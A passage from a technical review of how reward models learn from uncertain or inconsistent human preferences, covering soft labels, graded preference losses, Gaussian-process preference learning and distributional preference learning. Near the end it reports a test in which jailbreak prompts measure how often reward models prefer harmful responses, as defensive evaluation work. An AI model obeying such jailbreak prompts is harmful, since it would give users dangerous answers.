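They then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and measured how well the classifiers predicted the larger group's votes on other images. The error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 1.37 with soft labels from six people and 1.33 with votes from 51. It was 2.03 when every training image had one hard label.

Using fewer people did not save time. A soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a hard one about 1.8, so six soft labels took 192 seconds per image and 51 hard ones took about 92. Collecting exact probabilities may not have been worth the effort either. When Collins and colleagues ignored them and divided the probability equally between each person's top two categories, the error rose from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of error. They estimate that this simpler version would take 77 seconds per image.

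The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. The probabilities were therefore partly predictions of how others would vote, so it is less surprising that they resembled the results of a vote.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did not ask people to express their uncertainty as a number, citing evidence that people are poorly calibrated when they do. Instead, 480 participants viewed images of digits and marked each of 0 to 9 as "yes", "no" or "unsure", with about six people per image. Some images were ordinary handwritten digits, and others were computer-generated blends of two digits whose original labels came from a model.

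New annotations can help a classifier just by correcting wrong labels. To separate that benefit from the benefit of soft labels, Pavlovic and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels, on the new majority answer as a hard label, and on the full soft labels. On blended images that people disagreed about, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and softening them added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On disputed handwritten digits, softening added 0.9 to 4.9 points. The classifiers' probabilities also moved much closer to the human soft labels, partly because the test used the same kind of label as the training.

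The model's labels were a poor substitute for human ones. They differed from the majority human answer on about a third of the blended images. When one classifier learned from human soft labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of annotators who had been unsure, compared with only −0.10 when it learned from the model's labels.

Collins and colleagues accept that people misjudge probabilities, but argue that forcing an unsure person to give one hard label makes the problem worse. The digit results support a modest version of this argument, because a rough indication of confidence was enough. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" or as half of one made little difference to accuracy.

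The image studies show that people can usefully report doubt about what they see, but they leave open whether people can report being torn between values. A sharper photograph would settle whether a blurred object is a truck, while a clearer view of the two replies would not tell the overseer how much candour to give up for kindness.

### Grades and ties in chatbot data

Chatbot developers mostly use strength scales. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of replies and called one "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They could also say that neither reply was valid, but they could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and trained only on the pairs with the least doubt, dropping the 10% where even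 those three grades were far apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. The average would round to zero if, for example, two annotators slightly preferred one reply and the third slightly preferred the other.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways to use the grades, which they coded as m = 1, 2 or 3:

- Ignore the grade and minimize −log σ(d), where d is the reward gap in favour of the preferred reply.
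- Treat it as a margin and minimize −log σ(d − m), which asks for a bigger gap when the grade is higher.
- Treat it as a weight and minimize −m log σ(d), so that one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" answers.

The reward models scored 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7 respectively on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The later dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the weighting. But each grade averaged several people's judgments, so it mixed how strongly they felt with how much they agreed.

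*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested annotators' stated strength of preference and agreement between annotators separately, on a dataset with four annotations per comparison. The method fits larger reward gaps to comparisons with stronger signals. With each annotator's own rating of "slight" or "clear", ranked only against that person's other ratings, the score on a newer version of RewardBench rose by 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41). With agreement among the four annotators, it rose by 3.0 points. Response time did not help, perhaps because annotators were also answering other questions.

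This suggests that a second opinion is more useful than a confidence rating, at least for that benchmark. But a two-step scale gives the method little to rank, and a benchmark with one right answer per question can't reward a model for capturing one person's mixed feelings. Collecting several votes per item is also not always the best use of a fixed number of labels. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), AI judges that learned from one label on each of 50,000 prompts predicted people's preferences better than judges that learned from ten labels on each of 5,000. The two groups also used different training methods, so the labels may not explain the difference.

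Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators what each grade of preference means. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the reply, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. They prove that finer grades make learning less prone to fitting noise if the grades are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer a reply, yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, counted as 0.5, and they do so 40% of the time and choose that reply the other 60%, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06.

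More grades won't help if everyone overestimates how many people share their taste. In the experiments, five grades raised one reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data from 76.7% to 81.0%, but the researchers used a larger reward model to generate labels that were right on average. The definition also means that an overseer who loves a reply but expects most people to dislike it would have to mark it as worse, so the developer would learn her forecast of other people's preferences instead of her own preferences.

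Ties had less effect. Making a quarter of the training examples ties changed accuracy on unfamiliar data from 76.6% to 76.7% for one model and from 83.2% to 84.9% for another, and larger shares sometimes lowered it. The method of Liu and colleagues treats a tie as evidence that the rewards are equal. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the reward gap in its loss by 2z − 1, which is zero at 50%, so the system learns nothing from an evenly rated pair. This makes sense if the overseer couldn't tell which reply was better, but it discards useful information if she compared them carefully and found them equal. A developer can choose the right treatment only if the overseer has separate buttons for "can't tell" and "equal".

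### When people would rather flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested one form of refusal directly, again with invented kidney patients. They asked two groups the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 people in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

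The more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the second group, where people could also flip a coin, that patient gets 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the coin flips are dropped. The half-vote count should match the first group's 83% if people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced, so they leaned one way but still preferred not to decide.

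McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between two patients who differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. If 95% of forced votes went to one patient, a Bradley-Terry model would give a reward gap of about 3, whether people cared deeply about the difference or would rather have flipped a coin.

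A larger study, with 132 people in each group, compared possible reasons for indecision. People might flip a coin because the patients are too alike or too different, because both are deserving or neither is, or because each is better in some respect. "Too alike" was the best fit for 27% of those who ever flipped a coin, and "both deserving" for 21%. These percentages are rough, because the researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each model, and the better models predicted new answers only slightly better than a standard choice model. Still, they suggest that people would press a single "unsure" button for several different reasons.

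AI-generated labels may lose this information altogether. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the coin-flip option too, and they rarely took it, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "both patients are too similar".

### Allowing for an unreliable annotator

Instead of asking people how sure they are, a developer can estimate how far to trust them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to add this to the Bradley-Terry model. One gives each annotator k a probability q_k of reporting the answer that the model generates, and otherwise reverses it:

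P(k picks a over b) = q_k σ(d) + (1 − q_k) σ(−d)

The other multiplies the reward gap by a trust parameter:

P(k picks a over b) = σ(α_k d)

With a gap of 3, setting q to 0.8 or α to 0.4 lowers the chance of picking option a from 95% to 77%. With a gap of 10, the formula with q gives only 80%, while the one with α gives 98%. The kidney retests seem to fit the formula with α better, because people changed their answers on close pairs but hardly ever on easy ones.

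A single reliability score per annotator is too coarse if reliability depends on the subject, as consistency did in the harm ratings. An overseer who judges tone well may still be poor at judging whether a medical claim is true. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* therefore proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true values, given their knowledge and judgement. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

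Some errors are systematic, however. An overseer who can't see a bug in a program will reliably approve the program, and giving her approval less weight reduces the effect of the error but doesn't correct it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the overseer believes the system did. Her approval would then show that she values working programs rather than this faulty one.

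These adjustments all assume that the overseer has true values that her answers should match. If she is torn between the two story replies, her answers may waver as much as those of someone who barely read them, and a method that estimates trust from consistency would trust both people's answers less. That is reasonable for the careless reader, but it mistakes the overseer's value spread for elicitation error and discards it.

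## Gaussian-process models of noisy answers

Estimating how far to trust an annotator still gives only one fitted reward per reply, with no measure of how wrong that reward could be. A Bayesian learner represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and each answer shifts probability towards the functions that make the answer likely. Researchers often use a Gaussian process for this distribution when they don't know the utility function's shape. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set out the version for preferences that later work builds on.

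### A prior, a kernel and a noisy choice

Let v(a) be the value the overseer puts on option a. Before she answers any questions, the model gives the values of any finite set of options a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. Each draw from this prior is one possible assignment of values to all the options.

A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values of any two options, and so says which options she should value alike. A common choice makes the covariance fall with the distance between the options' descriptions:

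k(a, b) = exp( −distance² / (2ℓ²) )

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use the example of someone choosing between room temperatures, with ℓ set to 1.5 degrees. Temperatures one degree apart then have a correlation of 0.80, and temperatures five degrees apart have almost none. After 19 simulated comparisons, none of which involved 18 degrees, the model left it uncertain whether the person preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20, although she had never compared the two. It inferred this from her other answers and the assumption that nearby temperatures have similar values.

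The last ingredient is a rule for how values produce answers:

P(a over b) = Φ( (v(a) − v(b)) / (√2 σ) )

This is Thurstone's rule with the same standard deviation σ for every option. Each option contributes noise with variance σ², so a comparison has noise variance 2σ². The learner gets the posterior, the updated distribution over functions, by multiplying the prior by the probability of each answer and rescaling the result to sum to one.

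*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows this with eight comparisons. The options are customer-service decisions, such as whether to refund a buyer, simplified to numbers between 1 and 9. The person prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 6.5 to 5.5, 3.5 to 8.5, 1 to 9, 7 to 1.5, 4.5 to 7.5 and 3.5 to 4. If her answers are noise-free, the learner keeps only the functions that satisfy all eight inequalities. Options 6.5 and 7 won all four of their comparisons, while 7.5, 8.5 and 9 lost all of theirs, which suggests a peak near 6.5 or 7 and a drop soon after. The remaining functions can still rank 6.5 and 7 differently, because she never compared them, and can differ between 1.5 and 3.5, where she has given no answers. With 30 answers, the average of the remaining functions ranks the options as the true function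 does, though its values differ, since choices alone don't determine them.

To model noisy answers, the learner replaces each inequality with a Φ term. A function that breaks one of the eight inequalities then remains possible but gets less weight.

### One answer, then a contradictory one

The two replies about the short story are enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose v(A) and v(B) each have a prior variance of 1 and no correlation. The gap d = v(A) − v(B) then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Write τ² for that prior variance. When the overseer picks A on Monday, the posterior has

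mean of d = τ² √(2/π) / √(τ² + 2σ²)

variance of d = τ² − (mean of d)²

The variance formula is this simple because one choice gives evidence about the sign of the gap but not its size, so the average of d² stays at 2.

| | Noise variance 2σ² = 1 | Noise variance 2σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| After A on Monday | mean 0.92, variance 1.15 | mean 0.65, variance 1.58 |
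| After B on Thursday | mean 0, variance 0.58 | mean 0, variance 1.23 |

After Monday's answer, the learner favours A but still gives a 20% chance that B is the better reply, or 30% in the noisier case. Maximum likelihood estimated an infinite gap from the same answer. Thursday's answer brings the mean back to zero, and the variance falls again because a reversal is more likely when the gap is small. After two contradictory answers, the learner is therefore more confident that the gap is small than it was with no answers, which a point estimate of zero can't show.

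A noise-free likelihood fails on Thursday because no function fits both answers, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that reading each answer as "at least as good as" doesn't help. The two answers would then imply that the values are exactly equal, which has probability zero under a continuous prior.

The kernel affects these numbers as much as the noise does. If the two replies were so similar that their values had a correlation of 0.9, the prior variance of the gap would be 0.2 instead of 2, and Monday's answer would move the mean gap to only 0.15. The kernel also determines how the answer changes the estimated values of replies the overseer has not seen. If the value of a reply C has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's, then in the original case with 2σ² = 1, choosing A over B raises the expected value of A to 0.46, lowers that of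 B to −0.46 and raises that of C to 0.37.

### Approximating a lopsided posterior

After Monday's answer, the distribution of d is no longer normal. Her choice removes most of the probability from large negative values and almost none from large positive ones, so the distribution is skewed. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) gives an exact formula for this kind of posterior, called a skew Gaussian process, and a way to draw samples from it. Most researchers have instead approximated it with a normal distribution, which is easier to work with.

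Chu and Ghahramani used Laplace's approximation, which centres the normal distribution on the posterior's highest point and matches the posterior's curvature there. They proved that finding this point is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. But the highest point of a lopsided curve isn't its mean. For Monday's answer with 2σ² = 1, Laplace's approximation gives a mean of 0.77 and a variance of 1.06, while the correct values are 0.92 and 1.15. The estimated chance that B is better is then 23% instead of 20%.

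Expectation propagation takes the answers one at a time and adjusts the normal distribution to match the mean and variance that each answer implies. The match is exact for a single answer but approximate for many, because each adjustment relies on the approximations made for the others. Variational methods search for the normal distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior.

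Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared Laplace's approximation with expectation propagation on the related problem of sorting items into two classes, and favoured expectation propagation. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) likewise reports that expectation propagation usually covers the true posterior better. For preferences, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) includes a small example in which Laplace's approximation puts the mean far too low at some points. Laplace's approximation is still used because it is fast. *DT-PBO* (2025), a method for finding the option someone likes best, relies on it and leaves the alternatives to future work. A developer who wants the posterior mainly for its width should be more careful, since a poor approximation distorts the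 width.

### What the width and the noise term stand for

Chu and Ghahramani's formula for predicting a new answer keeps two kinds of uncertainty apart:

P(A over B | answers so far) = Φ( mean of d / √(variance of d + 2σ²) )

The variance of d represents the learner's uncertainty, while the noise variance 2σ² represents elicitation error and stays the same no matter how many answers arrive. After Monday's answer, the variance of d is 1.15, the noise variance is 1, and the predicted probability that she would pick A again is just over 73%.

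Benavoli and Azzimonti describe noise that arises when something disturbs the person's judgement, such as a draught while she is comparing temperatures, and noise that arises when she can't tell two close options apart and has to guess. In the second case the developer has partly created the noise by forcing a choice, as Benavoli and colleagues argue in the paper with the customer-service example. An overseer who may say "no noticeable difference" whenever two options differ in value by less than some threshold δ doesn't have to guess, and her answer means that the difference lies between −δ and δ. Unlike equality, "no noticeable difference" isn't transitive. If three replies are worth 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the threshold is 1, she can't separate neighbours but clearly prefers the third reply to the first.

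The posterior width also leaves out uncertainty about σ and the kernel's settings. Chu and Ghahramani set these to the values that make the observed answers most probable, then treat them as known. They mention that a full Bayesian treatment would average over the possible values, which takes much more computing. With only one answer, there is no way to tell whether 2σ² is 1 or 4, and so whether the learner's variance should be 1.15 or 1.58.

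### Making room for value spread

Suppose the overseer compares A and B a thousand times and chooses each half the time. With 2σ² = 1, the posterior for d concentrates around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the learner is almost certain that she values the replies equally. If she is actually torn between candour and kindness, that conclusion is false. The learner reaches it because the model assumes one fixed function and treats every reversal as error. Researchers have three main ways to extend the model.

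The smallest change is to give each option its own noise, so that 2σ² becomes s_A² + s_B², as in Thurstone's original formula. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a 2024 model by Sinaga and colleagues in which the noise varies this way. A reply can then have a large s because the overseer has mixed feelings about it, or merely because it is long and hard to judge.

Another extension uses several latent functions, say one for candour and one for kindness. This helps only if the model keeps them separate, because if she always adds the two with fixed weights, the sum is a single utility function and the spread disappears. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore also describe a version in which she prefers A only if it is better on every function, and otherwise reports a conflict.

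A mixture comes closest to the overseer who changes her mind between Monday and Thursday. On some days she answers from one function and on other days from another:

P(A over B) = w Φ(d₁ / (√2 σ)) + (1 − w) Φ(d₂ / (√2 σ))

Here w is the share of days on which the first function applies, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps under each function. If w is one half, the gaps are 3 and −3, and 2σ² is 1, she picks A half the time, just as she would with a single gap of zero. If B then improves by 0.2, the single-function model predicts that she will pick A 42% of the time. The mixture still predicts 50%, because such a small improvement doesn't change her choice on either kind of day. If she compares a second pair of replies with the same trade-off on the same day, the mixture predicts that she will choose the same style both times in more than 99% of cases, while the single-function model with independent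 errors predicts 50%.

So a developer could test for this kind of value spread without asking her to explain her answers. The test requires repeating questions over several days, with related pairs on each day.

### Choosing the next question

A posterior can also guide what to ask. Chu and Ghahramani suggested picking the comparison that should teach the learner most, and left this for later work. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, turned the idea into a method for robots. It picks the pair with the highest information gain:

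information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | v)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even chance. The left term is how unpredictable the answer looks to the learner now. The right term is how unpredictable it would remain if the learner knew the overseer's utility function, averaged over the functions the learner still considers possible. Subtracting the right term steers the learner away from questions the overseer would answer more or less at random.

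For the two story replies, again with 2σ² = 1, the learner's forecast is 50% before any answer, after one answer each way, and after a thousand answers that split evenly. But the information gain from asking again is about 0.4 bits in the first case, about 0.2 in the second and less than 0.001 in the third, because the learner then attributes almost all the remaining unpredictability to noise.

That is sensible if she is indifferent, but if she is torn, the method will stop asking about the pairs on which her values conflict. Detecting value spread requires repeating some questions that the information-gain rule would never choose.

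### Experiments with robots and control tasks

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their method in simulations of driving and of a robot throwing an object into a basket. They compared it with a Gaussian process trained on answers to random questions and with an active learner that assumed a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of features such as speed. When the true reward was curved, the Gaussian process fitted it better than the linear model did. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Actively chosen questions beat random ones in both simulations. However, the simulated people answered with exactly the Gaussian noise that the method assumes, so these results are not evidence about whether real people do.

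The researchers then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which were not shared with the robot. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Every method learned from 15 comparisons per person and was tested on five more.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
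| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences in favour of the active Gaussian process were statistically significant, but the test was small. With 50 test answers, 74% against 62% is a difference of six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence, because a good shot was the purpose of the exercise. The linear model did badly because a weighted sum of speed and angle always peaks at an extreme, so it can't rank a target in the middle highest.

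Mini-golf also suits a model with a single fixed function unusually well. Participants had written down a score for every target before the first question, so they were unlikely to feel torn between answers.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends the approach to neural networks, which have too many weights for a full posterior. The method trains a small network on eight answers and records the directions in which its weights move. It keeps a normal distribution over only 200 such directions and updates it after each new answer with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy readings. Drawing from the distribution gives different reward functions compatible with the answers so far, and the spread of their predictions replaces the Gaussian process's posterior width.

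They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, with 60 questions per task. A program generated the answers from the true rewards and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. The method predicted held-out answers better than three of four rival methods and about as well as the fourth, which took 780 minutes compared with 12 for the method.

The method's predictions improved only slightly faster with actively chosen questions than with random ones, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). An ensemble, which trains several networks separately and compares their predictions, gained much more from choosing its questions, but its final predictions were still worse. This suggests that the method's success came more from how it represents uncertainty than from how it chooses questions.

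Zhou and Biyik also replaced the generated answers with crowd-sourced ones. None of the five methods predicted these well, and active questions didn't beat random ones for any of them. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, which a single normal distribution can't represent. They suggest that a method that can keep several separate hypotheses might do better, perhaps one similar to earlier work on mixtures by Myers and colleagues.

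That explanation is plausible, but careless answers or individuals who wavered could have had the same effect. The good results so far come from generated answers and from ten people who had scores in mind, but the one test on ordinary crowd-sourced preferences went badly.

### How well the assumptions hold

The basic model assumes that errors average zero and are independent across answers. The lopsided ratings of inconsistent annotators cast doubt on the first assumption. The second fails whenever a passing impression of one reply affects several comparisons. Suppose an overseer values three replies equally and compares the first with each of the others. With independent errors, the first reply wins both comparisons a quarter of the time. If her impression of it stays the same across both comparisons, it wins both a third of the time, because it wins whenever her impression of it is the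 most favourable of the three.

Benavoli and Azzimonti tested the effect of ignoring this. They added one random error to the value of each of 16 temperatures, generated 80 comparisons from the resulting values, and fitted two models, one that allowed for the shared errors and one that treated every answer as independent. The second model fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and was much too confident. But if the error attached to each option never changed, the overseer could never reverse a choice, so a model of the Monday and Thursday answers would have to draw new errors for each session.

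Using a single σ for every comparison is also doubtful. The harm ratings suggested that a person's consistency depends on the subject, although the kidney studies partly support the idea, since people reversed their choices mostly on close pairs. Careless clicks are another problem because they can also happen on easy pairs. If someone clicks the wrong option 1% of the time even when the choice is obvious, the model can explain this only by keeping the gap between the options to about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. A vastly better reply then looks only moderately better. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as in the 2017 video-clip work, avoids this.

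Zhou and Biyik found their method sensitive to all its noise settings. When they assumed very little noise in the answers and a wide prior, its predictions improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse, because each answer moved the model too far. With the opposite settings, it hardly learned at all. A developer with only a few dozen real answers has little data for tuning these settings.

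The kernel's assumption of smoothness is reasonable for temperatures but can fail badly for text. Two replies about a medicine might be identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams and the other 50. A kernel based on similar wording might give their values a correlation of 0.99, so the gap between them would have a prior variance of 0.02. With 2σ² = 1, an overseer who picks the safe dose would then move the expected gap by less than 0.02. The learner would also be confident in this wrong estimate, because a narrow prior leads to a narrow posterior. Better features would fix this case, but someone has to know in advance which differences matter. Bıyık and colleagues list the need to design such features by hand as a limitation of their method.

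Computing time also limits the model. Chu and Ghahramani's method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct options, so ten times as many options take a thousand times as long. Approximations that summarize the data with a smaller set of representative points can make the time grow only in proportion to the amount of data. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a variational approximation to fit a large set of film preferences. Zhou and Biyik avoid the cubic growth by working with network weights, but their main experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

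## What preference data can and cannot identify

Faster computers and better kernels would ease the problems with Gaussian processes, but some limits would remain however many questions the overseer answered. Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would settle its value. Preference data cannot identify which of two accounts of the overseer's values is correct if both give every choice the same probability.

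### Comparisons have no unit

Thurstone's rule gives each reply an average felt value and a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot fully determine either. As with Bradley-Terry, adding the same amount to every average leaves every choice probability unchanged. So does multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number, because this scales the gaps and the noise equally and the ratio inside Φ stays the same.

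Suppose a third reply to the short-story question, C, is vague praise. These three sets of numbers look very different:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | mean 2, s.d. 1 | mean 120, s.d. 10 | mean 2.27, s.d. 1.41 |
| Reply B | mean 1, s.d. 1 | mean 110, s.d. 10 | mean 1.04, s.d. 1 |
| Reply C | mean 0, s.d. 2 | mean 100, s.d. 20 | mean 0, s.d. 2.10 |

All three sets predict that the overseer picks A over B 76% of the time, A over C 81% and B over C 67%. Set 2 is set 1 multiplied by 10, with 100 added to the means. A standard deviation of 10 means nothing without a unit, so it doesn't show that the overseer has very mixed feelings about A.

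Set 3 makes A more variable than B, whereas set 1 makes them equally variable, so set 3 isn't a shifted or rescaled copy of set 1. Both sets fit because three replies give only three percentages, which are too few to determine six numbers. Five replies give ten percentages, which are usually enough to determine how variable the replies are relative to one another. Even then, choices between two replies with the same mean split evenly whatever their standard deviations, so that comparison can't distinguish an overseer who is indifferent from one who is badly torn.

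Statisticians usually choose values by convention for the parameters that the data can't identify. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats the amount of noise as known and makes the scores sum to zero. If a model lets felt values rise and fall together, statisticians have to fix more parameters in advance. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes one such model that sets two of the variances to one and several of the covariances to zero. These choices do no harm if the developer only wants predictions, but they aren't findings about how torn someone is.

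### Two thresholds recover the mean and the spread

Fang and colleagues add a different kind of question, about one response at a time. For each response, the developer learns whether its felt value reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher one τ₂. They call the answers *anchor labels*. If the felt value is normal with mean r and standard deviation s, the chance of reaching threshold k is

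q_k = Φ( (r − τ_k) / s )

Write z_k for the number that satisfies Φ(z_k) = q_k. Then r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "excellent", and the overseer rates reply A at least acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 31% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1.33, in units now set by the distance between the thresholds.

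The proof assumes that the overseer's thresholds are fixed. If her threshold for "acceptable" varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, a reply with a true standard deviation of 1 will appear to have one of 1.41. The proof also assumes a normal distribution, because two points on a curve don't determine the rest of it.

In simulations where they knew the true means and standard deviations, Fang and colleagues recovered both more accurately with anchors than from comparisons alone. They then trained reward models on four real datasets in which annotators, or models used in their place, had disagreed. With the HelpSteer3 data and a small Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.4% for Bradley-Terry and 78.7% for Thurstone's rule without anchors. With anchors, it was between 79.9% and 83.8%, depending on their source. Results on a second benchmark were weaker, and with one of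 the other datasets an anchored model scored 58.2% against 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

Existing datasets rarely include anchor labels, so the anchors came from another reward model or an AI judge rather than from the annotators. The researchers used one of these to score every response and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. One of these models scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so some of the gain probably comes from copying a better model. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the 83.8% result used anchors from a judge that scores only 81.7%.

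The source of the anchors matters more for what the standard deviation means. In the proof, a response sometimes reaches a threshold and sometimes misses it, because the overseer's feelings vary. In the experiments, each response has a single score, so it always falls on the same side of a given threshold. If the network could predict those labels perfectly, the anchors would push every standard deviation towards zero. Any remaining spread must therefore partly reflect the network's errors in predicting the outside score. In one of the four datasets, the "annotators" who disagreed were ten reward models. The results support anchors as a training method, but they don't measure anyone's mixed feelings. To measure those, developers would need to ask the overseer herself, several times, whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

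### What a Bradley-Terry fit averages

Most developers fit the Bradley-Terry model, which has no standard deviations to estimate. It still returns a single ranking when the overseer's values vary, so it must combine the preferences she expresses in different states of mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how it does this. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or noise in one person's judgement.

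Fitted rewards provably rank options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to give each option any score. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each option must equal the number it actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so options with more wins get higher scores.

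The result can differ from the ranking by average utility, even with only three replies. Suppose the overseer cares most about candour on 60% of days and most about kindness on the other 40%, and never makes a mistake:

| | Candour days (60%) | Kindness days (40%) | Average utility | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B (warm) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 70% |
| C (vague praise) | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

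A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B always beats C, which raises its average chance of winning to 70%, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model therefore predicts that she picks A over B 42% of the time, but she does so 60% of the time.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. Suppose A were worth 5 on candour days instead of 10. Its average would drop to 3, below B's, but she would make the same choices, because 5 is still more than 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. In their example, a chatbot gives college advice mostly to well-off users, who slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a few other users badly need that information.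 The comparisons record which group is larger but not how much each group cares.

Ordinary noise is less of a problem, because Bradley-Terry provably gets the ranking right, apart from some unusual cases, if the variation is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Slips might come close to meeting that condition, but variation in the overseer's values often won't, because a torn overseer's feelings vary much more about a blunt reply than about a middling one. Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Borda count plays down extreme values, which hurts students who need grants but also limits the influence of anyone with extreme views.

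### Reporting a distribution for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation and fits them with Thurstone's formula. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible utilities. The distribution represents hidden context, not the learner's uncertainty, so it stays wide even with unlimited data.

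They summarize the effect of hidden context by the share of the total variance in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

This summary avoids the missing unit, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the ratio unchanged.

One test of the method used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the criterion used for each comparison. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

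They then used *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one:

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
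| Fixed list of utilities, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list of utilities, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

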